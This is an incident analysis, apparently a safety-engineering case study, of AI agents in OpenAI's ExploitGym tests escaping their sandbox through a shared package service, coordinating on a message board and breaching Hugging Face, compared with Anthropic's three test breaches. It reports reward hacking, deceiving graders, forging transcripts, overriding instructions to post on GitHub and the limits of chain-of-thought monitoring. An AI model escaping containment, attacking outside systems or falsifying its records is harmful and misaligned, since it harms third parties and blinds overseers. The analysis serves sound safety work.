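Researchers use the term reward hacking for this kind of behaviour, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the main model involved. In some cases, an agent broke into part of its training environment and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI had also trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

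Tasks that the agents could not solve also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, but ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or given the agents a way to report them and stop. It has since begun training models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely.

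### Was the hazard unrecognised?

OpenAI knew in general that an agent might try to reach the internet, and it had network controls to prevent this. The company had tested the sandbox and called the test environment "highly isolated". That description was accurate only if the package service gave agents access to packages and nothing else. The agents gained wider access through software flaws that even the service's developer had not known about, so those particular flaws were unrecognised hazards.

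But a team could have questioned the assumption about the package service without knowing of a flaw. In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "reverse" to the flow of packages would have led the team to ask what an agent could send back. Since many agents shared one service and the same credentials, the next question would have been whether one agent could read what another had written. These questions are easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI had also received several warnings.

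| Date | What the agents did | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | One wrote a file to the package service | None reported |
| 8 May | One with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the service | None reported |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team observed an agent doing this |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
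| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had made the service unavailable | Responders found that agents had administrator access, and took the service offline |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. For those leaders, the hazard was an unknown known, because others in the company had the evidence. The explanation is puzzling, since responders had identified the message board only eight days earlier. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its detection and response.

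Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this, writing in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in its accompanying post that they "should" have.

OpenAI also treated the problem as solved too soon when it repaired the service in early July. Staff removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and brought a rebuilt service online on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had removed one cause of the hazard but left others, as Waymo did with its school-bus recall.

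### The earlier incident with a long-running model

OpenAI had also seen a model escape from a sandbox in a different setting. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. Staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

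OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared, so the escape almost certainly happened before the July tests. But when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, it left these safeguards off because it was measuring hacking ability.

OpenAI therefore had a similar incident on record and a partial remedy for it, but did not apply the remedy to the tests in which agents had the most reason to break out. This is closer to Toulouse, where the experts also knew of precedents, than to Buncefield. OpenAI treated the safeguards as measures for deployment. Filters that block hacking would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that stops an agent when it attacks something outside the test need not affect its score on the assigned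 task.

Outsiders had given warnings too. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long cyberattacks. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

These warnings make "unrecognised" a poor description of the hazard as a whole, though it fits the individual software flaws. OpenAI knew that agents might escape and treated its sandbox as adequate. It should have reassessed the sandbox when a much more persistent model arrived, because a sandbox that has held only models that give up easily is largely untested.

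As with Cruise, almost all the evidence about who knew what comes from the company. Wijk and colleagues could not check it because their agreement excluded the earlier training incidents, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's investigation.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

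Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. By Anthropic's account, it found the incidents by looking back through its records. The evidence had been there for up to three months, and Anthropic found it about two days after it started searching.

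The causes differed from those at OpenAI. Anthropic's models were working in a partner-supplied test environment that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The models had received a fictional scenario and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

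Checking the network connection before each test would address the misconfiguration. It would have helped less at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct connection at first but created one. A hazard log should therefore list the two causes separately under the same hazard, with a different test for each.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry pattern. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, though the number alone does not show how many were as serious. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate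 the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. A shared log would also help with unknown knowns. With one, Anthropic might have started its search after OpenAI's first sandbox escape rather than after an attack on another company.

### Putting a rate on the hazard

Anthropic's review provides a number of runs from which to calculate a rate. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected runs across the three incidents:

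6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.00004

or about one run in 23,500. Runs within one incident share the same faulty setup, so it is safer to count three events. That gives one in 47,000, with a 95 per cent interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000 if the three incidents were independent.

At OpenAI, about 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined the attack. That is between 0.7 and 3.5 per cent, depending on the exact number launched, and more than 150 times Anthropic's rate per run. But OpenAI's agents shared credentials and techniques, gave each other tasks and recruited newcomers. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Statistically, this is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 independent events, and one event is weak evidence of how often another will happen. The difference in rates therefore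 does not show that OpenAI's models are 150 times as dangerous.

Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because in both companies' tests the assigned task was to break into something. In OpenAI's tests, the models also ran without the usual safeguards, often on tasks that may have been impossible, and some were allowed far more reasoning than customers can buy. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

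OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI published the ratio but not the two rates, and the ratio alone does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, for example, there would still be about 200 compromises in a million comparable runs.

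### Pausing while the hazard was unresolved

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and had blocked it fully by the next day. It cut most of the research environment's internet connections and removed the package service. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. A company needs a complete list of its running models before it can be sure it has stopped them all.

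On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

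OpenAI acknowledges that these restrictions significantly delayed its research, whereas NASA kept launching Shuttles while its engineers disputed whether the O-rings would seal. But OpenAI imposed the restrictions only after agents had attacked another company. Stopping one evaluation on 27 June would have been much less disruptive.

OpenAI decides case by case which work may resume. The conditions include a restricted environment, limits on network access, monitoring and review. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring (monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations where the model can use tools.

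Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to use smaller ones to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intend. This order is sensible, but OpenAI did not say which test results would justify restarting the run and which would keep it on hold. Without a standard set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI restarted because it had enough evidence or because it had waited long enough. Leong's rule for ending tracking also lacks a standard set in advance.

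The new emergency rule is more definite. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. The rule would also have been quick enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to gain administrator-level access after first extracting Hugging Face's data.

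### Can the monitoring be trusted?

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the estimate partly benefits from hindsight because the company had improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. A fairer test would use a kind of escape that the monitors' developers had not seen. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June the alert worked, but the evaluation continued.

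The method works for now partly because the agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. They tried to deceive the automated grader about their actions but seemed to assume that it would not read this reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to assume this in training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what they write there. If later models conceal their reasoning, the evidence that the method works will no longer apply.

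The records of what agents did are less reliable than they look, because agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the cases they noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out larger ones, because better forgeries would be harder to detect.

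OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use records the outside investigators did not have. OpenAI should settle this discrepancy before it uses transcripts to show that the hazard is resolved, for example by comparing the transcripts with records kept on machines the agents cannot reach.
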